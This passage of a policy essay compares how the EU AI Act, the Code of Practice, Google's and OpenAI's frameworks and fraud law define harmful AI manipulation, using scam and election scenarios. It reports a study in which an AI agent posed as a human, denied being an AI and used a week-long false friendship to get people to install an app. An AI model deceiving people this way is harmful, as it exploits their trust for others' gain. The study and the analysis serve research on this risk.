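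The descriptions also leave a gap. A persuader who conceals a goal but states only relevant truths is not open enough for lawful persuasion, but may not be undermining anyone's autonomy either. This matters little in practice because the Act does not require every influence to qualify as lawful persuasion. Article 5 bans only the listed techniques, so it does not prohibit influence that falls in the gap, although other laws may still apply.

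In the Commission's example, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster is not manipulative if it is transparent and its users have freely agreed. Announcing a technique is not always enough to make it acceptable, because point (a) still protects people who know about an influence but cannot resist it. The difference seems to be that the language learners chose the influence rather than merely being warned about it.

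The guidelines also treat compliance with other laws as evidence of lawful persuasion. For example, EU rules on political advertising restrict how campaigns use personal data to target voters, and targeted advertising that follows those rules is more likely to count as lawful persuasion. Under the guidelines, ordinary commercial advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so the Commission does not have to decide whether Galbraith was right about the manipulation of consumers.

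The EU uses the word "persuasion" inconsistently. The guidelines use it in a narrow, approving sense, but *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, warns that manipulative techniques can "persuade persons to engage in unwanted behaviours". This is the broad sense of the word, which includes persuasion by dishonest means. The inconsistency does little harm in a preamble, but it matters more in the Code of Practice, where the word is part of the definition.

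### The Code of Practice

The AI Act also imposes duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large risks that arise from these models' capabilities and can spread widely. Companies can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which was drafted under the lead of independent experts appointed by the Commission. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models covered by the duties, and assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The rules on models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

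Appendix 1.4 of the chapter names four systemic risks that every company following it must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The appendix describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" of either whole populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

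This definition differs from the Act's ban in nearly every element. It covers beliefs as well as behaviour, so people need not act on their new beliefs. It does not require harm to any individual. The appendix adds that the relevant capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum for the damage. The Act can protect a single ordinary user, whereas the Code requires the target to be either a large population or someone with unusual power. A chatbot that talked a central bank governor into a disastrous interest rate cut would have only one target, but the cut would affect millions of people.

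The Code draws particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. Its definition of the risk requires neither, though secrecy makes the risk more serious. This treatment of awareness roughly suits a safety framework.

The list of means is more troublesome. It includes persuasion alongside deception as a way of manipulating people, and the appendix does not limit it to dishonest persuasion. The list omits manipulation in the ordinary sense, such as exploiting fear or guilt. It also includes personalised targeting, which fits poorly with the other two because it is a way of choosing what to say to whom. A doctor does this whenever she explains a diagnosis differently to a child and an adult.

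If persuasion includes honest argument, the definition has to rely on the word "distortion" to separate harmful influence from the rest, but the appendix does not define that word. Under the guidelines on Article 5, material distortion involves impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and goes beyond lawful persuasion. If "distortion" had the same meaning in the appendix, a model that changed a million minds with accurate and fairly presented evidence would not have distorted anything. The definition would then use "persuasion" in its broad sense but cover only the dishonest kind.

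The chapter itself gives this reading some support, because companies are asked to interpret it together with guidance on the AI Act from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. But the guidelines interpret "material distortion" as part of a narrow reading of a ban, whereas "strategic distortion" appears in the Code in a list of risks to assess. Someone could reasonably take strategic distortion to mean any planned effort to push public opinion away from where it would otherwise have been, which would include an honest campaign if it was large enough.

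A different appendix lists the capability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" among those that can give rise to systemic risk. Its list of propensities includes a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and gives manipulating and deceiving as examples, but not persuading. The drafters may have thought of persuasion as a skill that is dangerous because of what people could do with it, but not as misconduct when a model engages in it. That position would be defensible, because a model that argues extremely well can serve a propagandist or a teacher, just as a model that knows a lot of chemistry can serve a poisoner or a pharmacist.

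### How the Code turns its definition into a test

Companies following the Code have to write *risk scenarios*, which describe how each risk might come about. The chapter requires an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail but does not supply them, so the companies decide much of what the definition means in practice. A developer whose only scenario is a foreign government spreading invented stories before an election will test for different things than one that also considers an adviser slowly steering a minister.

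The company must then divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It may also consider the model's propensities, but it cannot define the tiers by these alone. A company that counted how often its model appealed to guilt or invented a deadline would also need to measure the model's ability to change what people believe or do, which is closer to what Akbulut and colleagues call efficacy.

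This requirement makes the ambiguity about persuasion harder to avoid. Experiments seldom separate the effects of honest and dishonest arguments, so the easiest tier to measure is one defined by a certain amount of opinion change, whether or not the arguments are honest. A company that adopted such a tier would end up with something like OpenAI's old persuasion scale. To avoid this, it would have to compare a model instructed to manipulate with one that argues openly and honestly for the same conclusion.

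Companies must normally also appoint independent outside evaluators, who will have to interpret "persuasion" too. If their interpretation differs from the company's, the two may disagree about whether a model has reached a tier even if they agree on every measurement.

Influence that falls outside Appendix 1.4 may still come under the Code. When companies look for further systemic risks, they have to consider a longer list of examples, including risks to public mental health, risks to democratic processes and risks from false content. A company may conclude after analysis that its model poses no systemic risk of these kinds, but it must always assess harmful manipulation.

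### Google's threshold

Version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) and the Code both have a category called "harmful manipulation", but they define it differently. Google's glossary defines it as the risk that people misuse models "with high manipulative capabilities" in ways that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. The glossary does not define "manipulative", so the definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not what kind of influence must cause it.

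A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if it is good enough at manipulation to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among people who interact with it in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must also be reasonably likely to result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory, notes that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that it may change its approach substantially.

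Three requirements narrow Google's threshold. The model has to change both beliefs and behaviour, whereas changing either is enough under the Code. The change has to be systematic, so a single success would not count. Google must also have identified the context as high-stakes, though the framework does not list such contexts. Public policy, finance and health may be among them, since Google DeepMind has run experiments in those areas.

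Google counts only harm beyond what would have happened without generative AI. If human swindlers could already do just as much damage, a model that merely imitated them would add nothing. Because the comparison excludes all generative AI, Google cannot excuse its model at this stage by pointing to a competitor's equally manipulative chatbot. Later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That may be true of any single release, but several companies could each use the argument to justify releasing a model that none of them would have wanted to release first.

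Perhaps the largest restriction is that the category covers only misuse, which Google defines as harm by "threat actors", so a person has to be using the model to manipulate others. It would not cover a chatbot that learned in training to flatter its users into bad decisions without anyone asking it to. The framework has another category for models that act against their developers' intentions, but its threshold concerns the ability to evade oversight and undermine human control. A model could fall below that threshold and still be very good at exploiting its users. The AI Act, by contrast, covers manipulation that no human intended, if its other conditions are met.

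Google also has no threshold for manipulation below severe harm. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced a "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm from biological and similar weapons, and from models that might escape human control. Google may add such levels for other risks. At present, a model that enabled a good deal of manipulation, but not on a severe scale, would not trigger the framework's safeguards.

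The framework does not define "manipulative", but Google DeepMind's own researchers define manipulation by its method. The company's evaluators may well use that definition, so the omission could matter less than it seems. However, the framework does not require them to use it. An evaluator who ignored the word would test only results, meaning whether the model can change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. A model that did this by honest means would then also count.

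### OpenAI's abandoned category and the speed of harm

OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category has the fewest elements. A model's grade did not depend on the method of persuasion or on the target's awareness or circumstances, and only the highest level referred to the target's interests.

The company removed the category in April 2025 and now requires, among other things, that a tracked risk be "instantaneous or irremediable". Google keeps the category, although it accepts that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It uses these points only as a reason not to recommend very costly protection against theft of the model. Under the Code, high speed and irreversibility contribute to a risk being systemic, but a risk can qualify without either.

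OpenAI's criterion makes sense for deciding which risks need an emergency response. If a model can help someone release a pathogen, the developer has no second chance. A slow harm leaves time to react, but only if someone is watching and the harm is visible while still small. A gradual change in what millions of people believe is hard to attribute to a chatbot at any stage, and by the time researchers have shown a connection, the election or referendum may be over. Election results are also difficult to reverse, so slow influence can still cause nearly irremediable harm.

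European law limits the practical effect of OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category from its framework. If OpenAI relies on the Code to meet its duties under the AI Act, it still has to assess harmful manipulation and set measurable tiers for it. It would also have to withhold a model from release in the EU if it found the risk unacceptable.

### The definitions compared

The table lists the elements of each definition. "Not specified" means that the text leaves the element open, so a case can qualify regardless of that element.

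| Element | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4 | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability, by any technique | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | "Manipulative capabilities", without a definition | Anything that convinces |
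| Target's awareness | Unaware if the technique is subliminal; otherwise may be aware but unable to resist | Not specified | Unawareness makes the risk more serious but is not required | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who is targeted | Any person or group | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | People in "high stakes contexts" that Google has identified | Anyone |
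| Effect on decisions | Appreciably impairs informed decisions and leads to a different choice | Materially distorts behaviour | Strategically distorts behaviour or beliefs | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour | Changes beliefs, or leads people to act on them |
| Level of harm | Significant, whether actual or reasonably likely | Significant, whether actual or reasonably likely | No minimum; could undermine democracy and fundamental rights | Severe, and additional to harm without generative AI | Not specified, except that a "critical" model can make people act against their interests |
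| Scale | One victim is enough | One victim is enough | Large, unless the target is a high-stakes decision-maker | Large | Not specified at the lower levels; "country-wide" at "high" |

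## Whether one category can cover fraud and mass influence

The Code of Practice and Google's framework both focus on large-scale harm, so neither clearly covers one pensioner who loses his savings to fraud. Yet people who worry about persuasive chatbots have victims like him in mind. A single category for fraud and mass influence needs wording that covers both him and a misled electorate. Fraud law is a good place to start, because it already has to distinguish fraud from hard selling.

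### What fraud is in law

Under the UK Parliament's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a person commits fraud by false representation if he meets three conditions:

1. He states or implies something untrue or misleading, and knows that it is or might be so.
2. He does this dishonestly.
3. He intends to make a gain for himself or someone else, to cause someone a loss, or to expose someone to a risk of loss.

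Only gains and losses of money or other property count. A representation can be about a state of mind, so a scammer's claim to care about his victim may be as fraudulent as his claims about the fund.

The offence combines a dishonest method with an intended result, but the result need not happen. If the retired man's bank blocks his transfer, the criminals have still committed fraud. The words "might be" matter for AI because they cover someone who has no idea whether his claim is true and dishonestly makes it anyway. The honest error is not fraud, because nobody acted dishonestly.

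The Act also counts it as fraud to dishonestly withhold information that the law requires a person to disclose, or to abuse a position of financial trust, as when a carer with access to an old woman's bank account secretly pays herself. The carer doesn't change anyone's mind, so a category for harmful influence can leave her out.

American wire fraud has a similar structure. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to send an interstate or foreign electronic communication to carry out a scheme to defraud or to obtain money or property by false pretences. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The Third Circuit's *Fraud Offenses*, model jury instructions for one group of federal courts, explains that half-truths and concealment can be fraudulent. The falsehood must be material, meaning a reasonable person might consider it important to the decision. Prosecutors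 need not prove that anyone believed it or lost anything.

Two Supreme Court cases cited in the same instructions show that wire fraud requires a scheme aimed at money or property, but not an intent to cause economic loss. In *Kousisis* (2025), contractors won public contracts by falsely promising to buy materials from a disadvantaged business. The Court upheld the conviction although nobody had proved that they meant to cause an economic loss. In *Kelly* (2020), officials closed traffic lanes to punish a mayor who had not endorsed the governor. The Court overturned their wire fraud convictions because the scheme did not aim at money or property.

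The fabricated campaign is therefore probably not fraud in either country if its organisers want only votes. It could be fraud if the chatbot used the same invented facts to collect donations, even though the lie and the damage to the voter's judgement would be the same.

Fraud law also barely covers the companies that build general-purpose models. The British Act punishes anyone who supplies a program knowing it was designed or adapted for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. A company that sells an ordinary assistant does neither, even if the assistant proves very good at defrauding people. A hazard definition therefore has to set out when such a model needs safeguards.

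### Evidence on AI scams and phishing

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) states that the bureau had not detailed such losses before.

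AI-related complaints accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The true share could be higher or lower. The label means only that a complaint refers to AI, so it could include a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI but was run entirely by human scammers. But the FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, and some victims never complain.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the investment scam, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a romantic or friendly relationship over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Twenty-two participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.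 The agent delayed its replies, added small typos and denied being an AI if asked.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and one called it "a very good listener".

The experiment shows that an AI could keep up a false friendship for a week and use it to get people to install an app. It is weaker evidence that AI is better at fraud than people are. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have wanted more. People are also much more likely to agree to install a free app than to hand over their savings.

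Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate, polish and draft messages. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust, and senior specialists then took over to get the money. None of the interviewees knew of a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and one reason was that forced labour was still cheaper.

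Phishing, the method behind the password email, takes much less time. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails realistic and not very suspicious, and were more suspicious of a comparison set of phishing emails. Across 35 AI-written emails, the better personalised ones tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that cheap messages are not always convincing. That study asked people what they would do with a simulated email, and its participants knew they were judging phishing, so a busy employee who isn't looking for a trick may behave differently.

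### Five candidate definitions

A category that covers both fraud and mass influence could use one of five definitions:

1. *Deception*: influence that causes false beliefs in pursuit of a goal.
2. *Vulnerability*: influence that exploits a bias, an emotional state or a personal circumstance.
3. *Method*: influence that misrepresents facts or subverts reasoning.
4. *Harm*: influence of any kind that causes serious harm.
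5. *Reach*: influence of any kind on large populations or powerful people.

The table applies them to the seven test cases, with a reason wherever the answer is open to dispute.

| Case | Deception | Vulnerability | Method | Harm | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Password email | Yes | Disputed: trusting the IT staff may not be a weakness | Yes | Disputed: depends on what the password opens | No |
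| Accurate campaign | Disputed: yes if it poses as neutral | No | Disputed: yes if its omissions mislead | Disputed: people disagree about whether the result is harmful | Yes |
| Fabricated campaign | Yes | Disputed: a sensible voter can believe a good lie | Yes | Disputed: false beliefs may not count as serious harm by themselves | Yes |
| Pleading companion | Disputed: only if she believes the app is lonely | Yes | Yes | Disputed: serious only if she becomes dependent | Disputed: she is one person, but the app may have millions of users |
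| Conspiracy correction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Honest error | No | No | Disputed: the statement is false, but nobody aims to mislead | Disputed: depends on how much she loses | No |

The deception definition covers both frauds and the fabricated campaign, and it leaves out the accurate campaign as long as the chatbot is open about which side it supports. But it misses influence that needs no false belief. Suppose a gambling app detects when a recovering addict is at his lowest and truthfully tells him then that he has £20 of free bets. He may lose as much as the retired man does, without believing anything untrue.

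The vulnerability definition covers the gambling app but may miss a forged email that would fool anyone. It could also include most advertising.

The method definition combines these two and is close to what El-Sayed and colleagues call manipulation. It covers fraud and dishonest mass influence, but whether it excludes the accurate campaign depends on what counts as misrepresentation. If omissions count only when the chatbot has led people to expect a balanced account, the definition covers those of a supposedly neutral election guide but not those of an openly partisan chatbot.

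If the definition also requires a repeated pattern of misleading people, it excludes the honest error. But it still sets no minimum level of harm, so it includes a shopping assistant that falsely tells every customer that a jumper suits them.

The harm definition can include the scam, the email, both campaigns and the honest error, if the consequences are bad enough. But it does not distinguish argument from manipulation. It puts the sound advice that led a man to an eating disorder in the same category as the investment scam, and it will usually include both campaigns or neither. Anyone who wants to exclude the good advice and the accurate campaign has to add a condition about the method.

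The reach definition also groups a true campaign with a fabricated one, along with public health advice and most political speeches. It leaves out both frauds, at least while they have only a few ordinary victims.

### One victim and a million

The official definitions depend on scale in different ways, so it helps to apply them to the same scam at two scales, first when it targets one retired man and then when it targets a million people.

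The European Commission's Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation by its targets, which are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A scam aimed at an ordinary pensioner's savings therefore falls outside the definition, but it might qualify if the victim were a serving finance minister, even if only his private savings and no public decision were involved.

The scam fits the Code's wording fairly well if it has a million targets. It distorts behaviour through deception, and it works through long conversations with people who don't know what is happening, which the Code specifically mentions. It is unclear, though, whether "targeting" refers to the people the scammers contact or the people they defraud. The interviewees in Gressel and colleagues' study described sending greetings in bulk and then dropping anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply, so a million people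 might get the first message but only a few hundred might be drawn into the false friendship.

The definition does not limit the category to public life, though the Code's emphasis on democratic processes and fundamental rights could also suggest that private savings fall outside it. Under the Code, companies should settle doubts about its list of risks partly by considering the probability and severity of harm, which favours including a scam this large.

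Google's category requires a risk of "large scale harm", so the loss of one man's savings doesn't qualify. The million-person scam could qualify if Google has identified finance as a high-stakes context and if the scam causes severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The second condition could be decisive, because a developer would have to estimate how much its model adds to a crime that is already widespread. People reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, mostly in complaints that didn't mention AI.

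The Code and Google's framework both assess models rather than individual crimes. A model that can talk one man out of his savings can hold the same conversation with thousands of others at once, and the Code lists this kind of scalability among the sources of systemic risk. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a model's success in a test because it persuaded only one person. The test shows most of the skill a larger scam would need, though criminals would still have to find the victims, collect the money and launder it.

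### Adding up losses and votes

Scale is harder to judge when the harm to each person is small. A hypothetical scam contacts a million people, and 200 of them lose £50,000 each. A hypothetical campaign talks with a million voters, and 10,000 of them switch from party B to party A. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives it to A, so the margin shifts by 20,000 votes in A's favour.

| Measure | Scam | Campaign |
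|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who act differently | 200 | 10,000 |
| Largest loss to one person | £50,000 | None |
| Total money lost | £10 million | None |
| Average loss per person contacted | £10 | None |
| Effect on who governs | None | A wins if B would otherwise have won by fewer than 20,000 votes |

Counting the people who act differently makes the campaign look 50 times worse than the scam, even if party B was going to win by a million votes. Counting the money lost makes the campaign look harmless. Using the average loss per person makes the scam look trivial too, because it averages 200 ruined retirements over a million people, most of whom only ignored a message.

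No single measure of harm works for both fraud and mass influence, because their harms add up differently. Each victim of a scam suffers a serious loss whatever happens to the others. One voter who switches usually changes nothing, but thousands of switches can change who wins an election. The outcome changes only if the switches overcome the leading candidate's margin. If a candidate is ahead by 20,001 votes and the switches narrow the gap by 20,000, that candidate still wins.

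A developer can't know the margin in advance, but it could estimate the chance that the campaign would change the winner. If that chance were 5%, the developer would have to compare a 5% chance of a different government with a loss of £10 million. There is no agreed way to put a monetary value on a change of government, and Party A's supporters might consider the change a benefit.

### Simon's objection

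The invented campaign assumes that a chatbot can hold a million conversations and that 1% of the voters will switch. Simon (2026), who researches the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that chatbots persuade people in experiments, but doubts that this will carry over to large effects in the world. He calls persuading people in experiments the "easy" part and says it is harder to get their attention and shift views they already hold.

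Cost estimates give some support to his caution. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, the 10,000 switches would cost $480,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million. That saving of a quarter to a half is far smaller than one would expect from the cost of generating a chatbot's text alone, because campaigns still have to pay to reach people who will listen.

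The objection is much less reassuring about fraud. A campaign needs many people to listen, while a scam can fail with 99.9% of the people it contacts and still make a lot of money. Scammers look for people who are lonely and quick to reply, so they concentrate their effort on those who are already listening. They also do not usually have to change a settled view, because few people have firm opinions about a fund they have never heard of.

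Getting attention would also be less of an obstacle if a company's assistant that people already consult every day slanted its answers about an election. Its users' political views would still be hard to change, so Simon's doubts would apply in part.

Simon's argument is a reason to seek evidence from real campaigns before treating a laboratory result as a forecast, but it doesn't show that mass influence should have no category. A safety framework covers what could happen as well as what has happened, and a capability that has little effect today may have more once campaigns learn how to reach people.

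### Arguments for and against a single category

Fraud and dishonest campaigning use some of the same skills. Both require a model to invent plausible claims, keep its story consistent and identify what persuades the person it is talking to. A safeguard that made a model less likely to invent evidence would help prevent both.

A single category also avoids gaps. Suppose a chatbot spreads a false rumour that a bank is about to fail, and thousands of people rush to withdraw their money. The rumour reaches a mass audience and causes financial losses, but its author may be a foreign government that wants panic rather than profit. A fraud team could call this political influence and an election team could call it a financial crime, so neither would assess it. The same could happen with a fake charity that raises money for a real political cause. If one team has to assess all dishonest influence,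 it can't pass such cases to another team.

However, fraud and mass influence may share only some skills. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, persuasion came mostly from facts, and tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, personalisation was associated with lower suspicion. Participants in the romance-baiting experiment praised the AI's warmth and attention, and its success didn't depend on a large number of facts. These studies measured different things, so they don't prove that the skills are separate. But a model's score for shifting opinions on a tax policy may be a poor guide to its ability to befriend a potential fraud victim.

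Fraud and mass influence also need different tests, so one combined score for both would mean very little. If one person in 5,000 falls for the scam, as in the invented figures above, a researcher would need about 15,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one victim. Researchers instead have to start with people who are already willing to talk, and use a harmless request in place of the theft. Detecting a one-point shift in a close vote would take roughly 40,000 people in each of two groups by the usual statistical standards, so researchers measure attitudes on a scale instead.

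The defences against fraud and mass influence also differ. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, and the FBI has a team that tries to recover money if victims report a fraud quickly. But after polling day, nobody can take back a vote cast by someone a chatbot misled, so the main defences in elections come earlier. They include requiring campaigns to disclose who is behind a chatbot and leaving rivals free to answer it.

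The most serious argument against a single category is the danger to political speech. The public loses little when a regulator suppresses an investment pitch that it wrongly judged misleading. But if the regulator could also suppress political arguments that it thinks subvert voters' reasoning, a government could use that power against its opponents. Fraud law mostly avoids this problem because it is limited to money and property.

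A ban endangers legitimate political speech much more than a duty to test models does. Measuring how well a model lies to voters doesn't silence anyone. But safeguards introduced because of the test could make the model refuse legitimate political work, and a company's view of what counts as misleading politics might not be neutral. This is a good reason for separate rules on how to handle political influence, but a weaker reason for separate definitions of dishonesty, because a statement's topic doesn't change whether it is a lie.

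### Whether the password email is a cyberattack

The password email could instead belong to a category for cyberattacks, because the sender persuades someone only in order to get into a computer system. Google's cyber domain covers help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a cyberattack, which could easily include writing the email, but its threshold requires severe harm from high-impact attacks. The European Commission's Code similarly limits its cyber category to large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

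One email to one ordinary employee may fall outside both categories, because it reaches too few people to count as harmful manipulation under the Code and may be too crude to count as a serious cyberattack. If the email obtains a password that opens a power company's control system, it becomes the first step of an attack that the cyber category should cover.

Phishing fits awkwardly into the FBI's crime statistics. It was the most common complaint in 2025, with 191,561 reports, but it appears neither in the bureau's chart of cyber threats nor in its chart of the five most common kinds of cyber-enabled fraud. The average reported loss was about $1,100 per phishing complaint, compared with about $118,500 for investment scams. The phishing figure probably understates the damage, because the bureau gives each complaint only one crime type. If a thief uses a password stolen through phishing to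 redirect a company's payments, the loss may appear under another heading.

One reason to treat the phishing email as a cyberattack is that technical defences can limit the harm even if the employee believes it. A second login check can stop the thief from using her password, and the company can restrict what her account can access. No equivalent defence protects the retired man, because he logs in to his own account and sends the money himself.

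It is probably best to count the damage from impersonation under cyberattacks and test the skill under manipulation as well. Cyber-risk teams may concentrate on software flaws and manipulation teams on opinions, so each could assume that the other is testing impersonation unless the company explicitly assigns it to one of them.

### One category with two thresholds

A single category need not have a single measure of severity. It could use the method definition to decide which influence is dishonest, and then ask whether the model reaches either of two thresholds:

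- The individual threshold concerns serious losses of money, health or safety. A model reaches it if it can repeatedly lead ordinary people into such losses.
- The population threshold concerns collective and high-stakes decisions. A model reaches it if it could plausibly change the result of an election, or a decision by someone with unusual power, even if no individual loses much.

The individual threshold covers the investment scam, and the population threshold covers the fabricated campaign if it is large enough. The password email meets the method definition, and its severity depends on what the password opens. The conspiracy correction and the accurate, openly partisan campaign use honest methods, so the thresholds don't apply to them. The pleading companion uses a bad method but reaches neither threshold if it only keeps people online for another half minute. It could reach the individual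 threshold if many of its users became seriously dependent.

American fraud law already adjusts for scale and vulnerability without creating a new offence for each. The Third Circuit's instructions cite a law that adds up to five years to the sentence for telemarketing fraud, or up to ten if the fraud had at least ten victims over 55 or targeted people over that age.

A developer would still have to report results for the two thresholds separately. If it averaged them, a model that was very good at fraud but unable to influence elections could get a reassuringly moderate score. The developer would also have to decide how large a loss counts as serious and how likely a model must be to change an election, and neither number follows from the definition.

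This arrangement depends heavily on judging whether a method is dishonest. A company that wants to release a very persuasive model has an incentive to describe the model's misleading omissions as ordinary advocacy. Outside evaluators would need access to whole conversations, because a fact that is fair in one conversation may be misleading in another.

The larger drawback is that the category excludes honest influence, however powerful it becomes. Suppose the owner of the most popular assistant openly supports one party and uses only accurate arguments, but no rival can reach nearly as many voters. This is objectionable because it gives one company too much power over an election, and calling its arguments manipulation would misdescribe the problem. The European Commission's Code lists concentration of power among the other risks that developers should consider. The case fits better there,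 although a developer may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.
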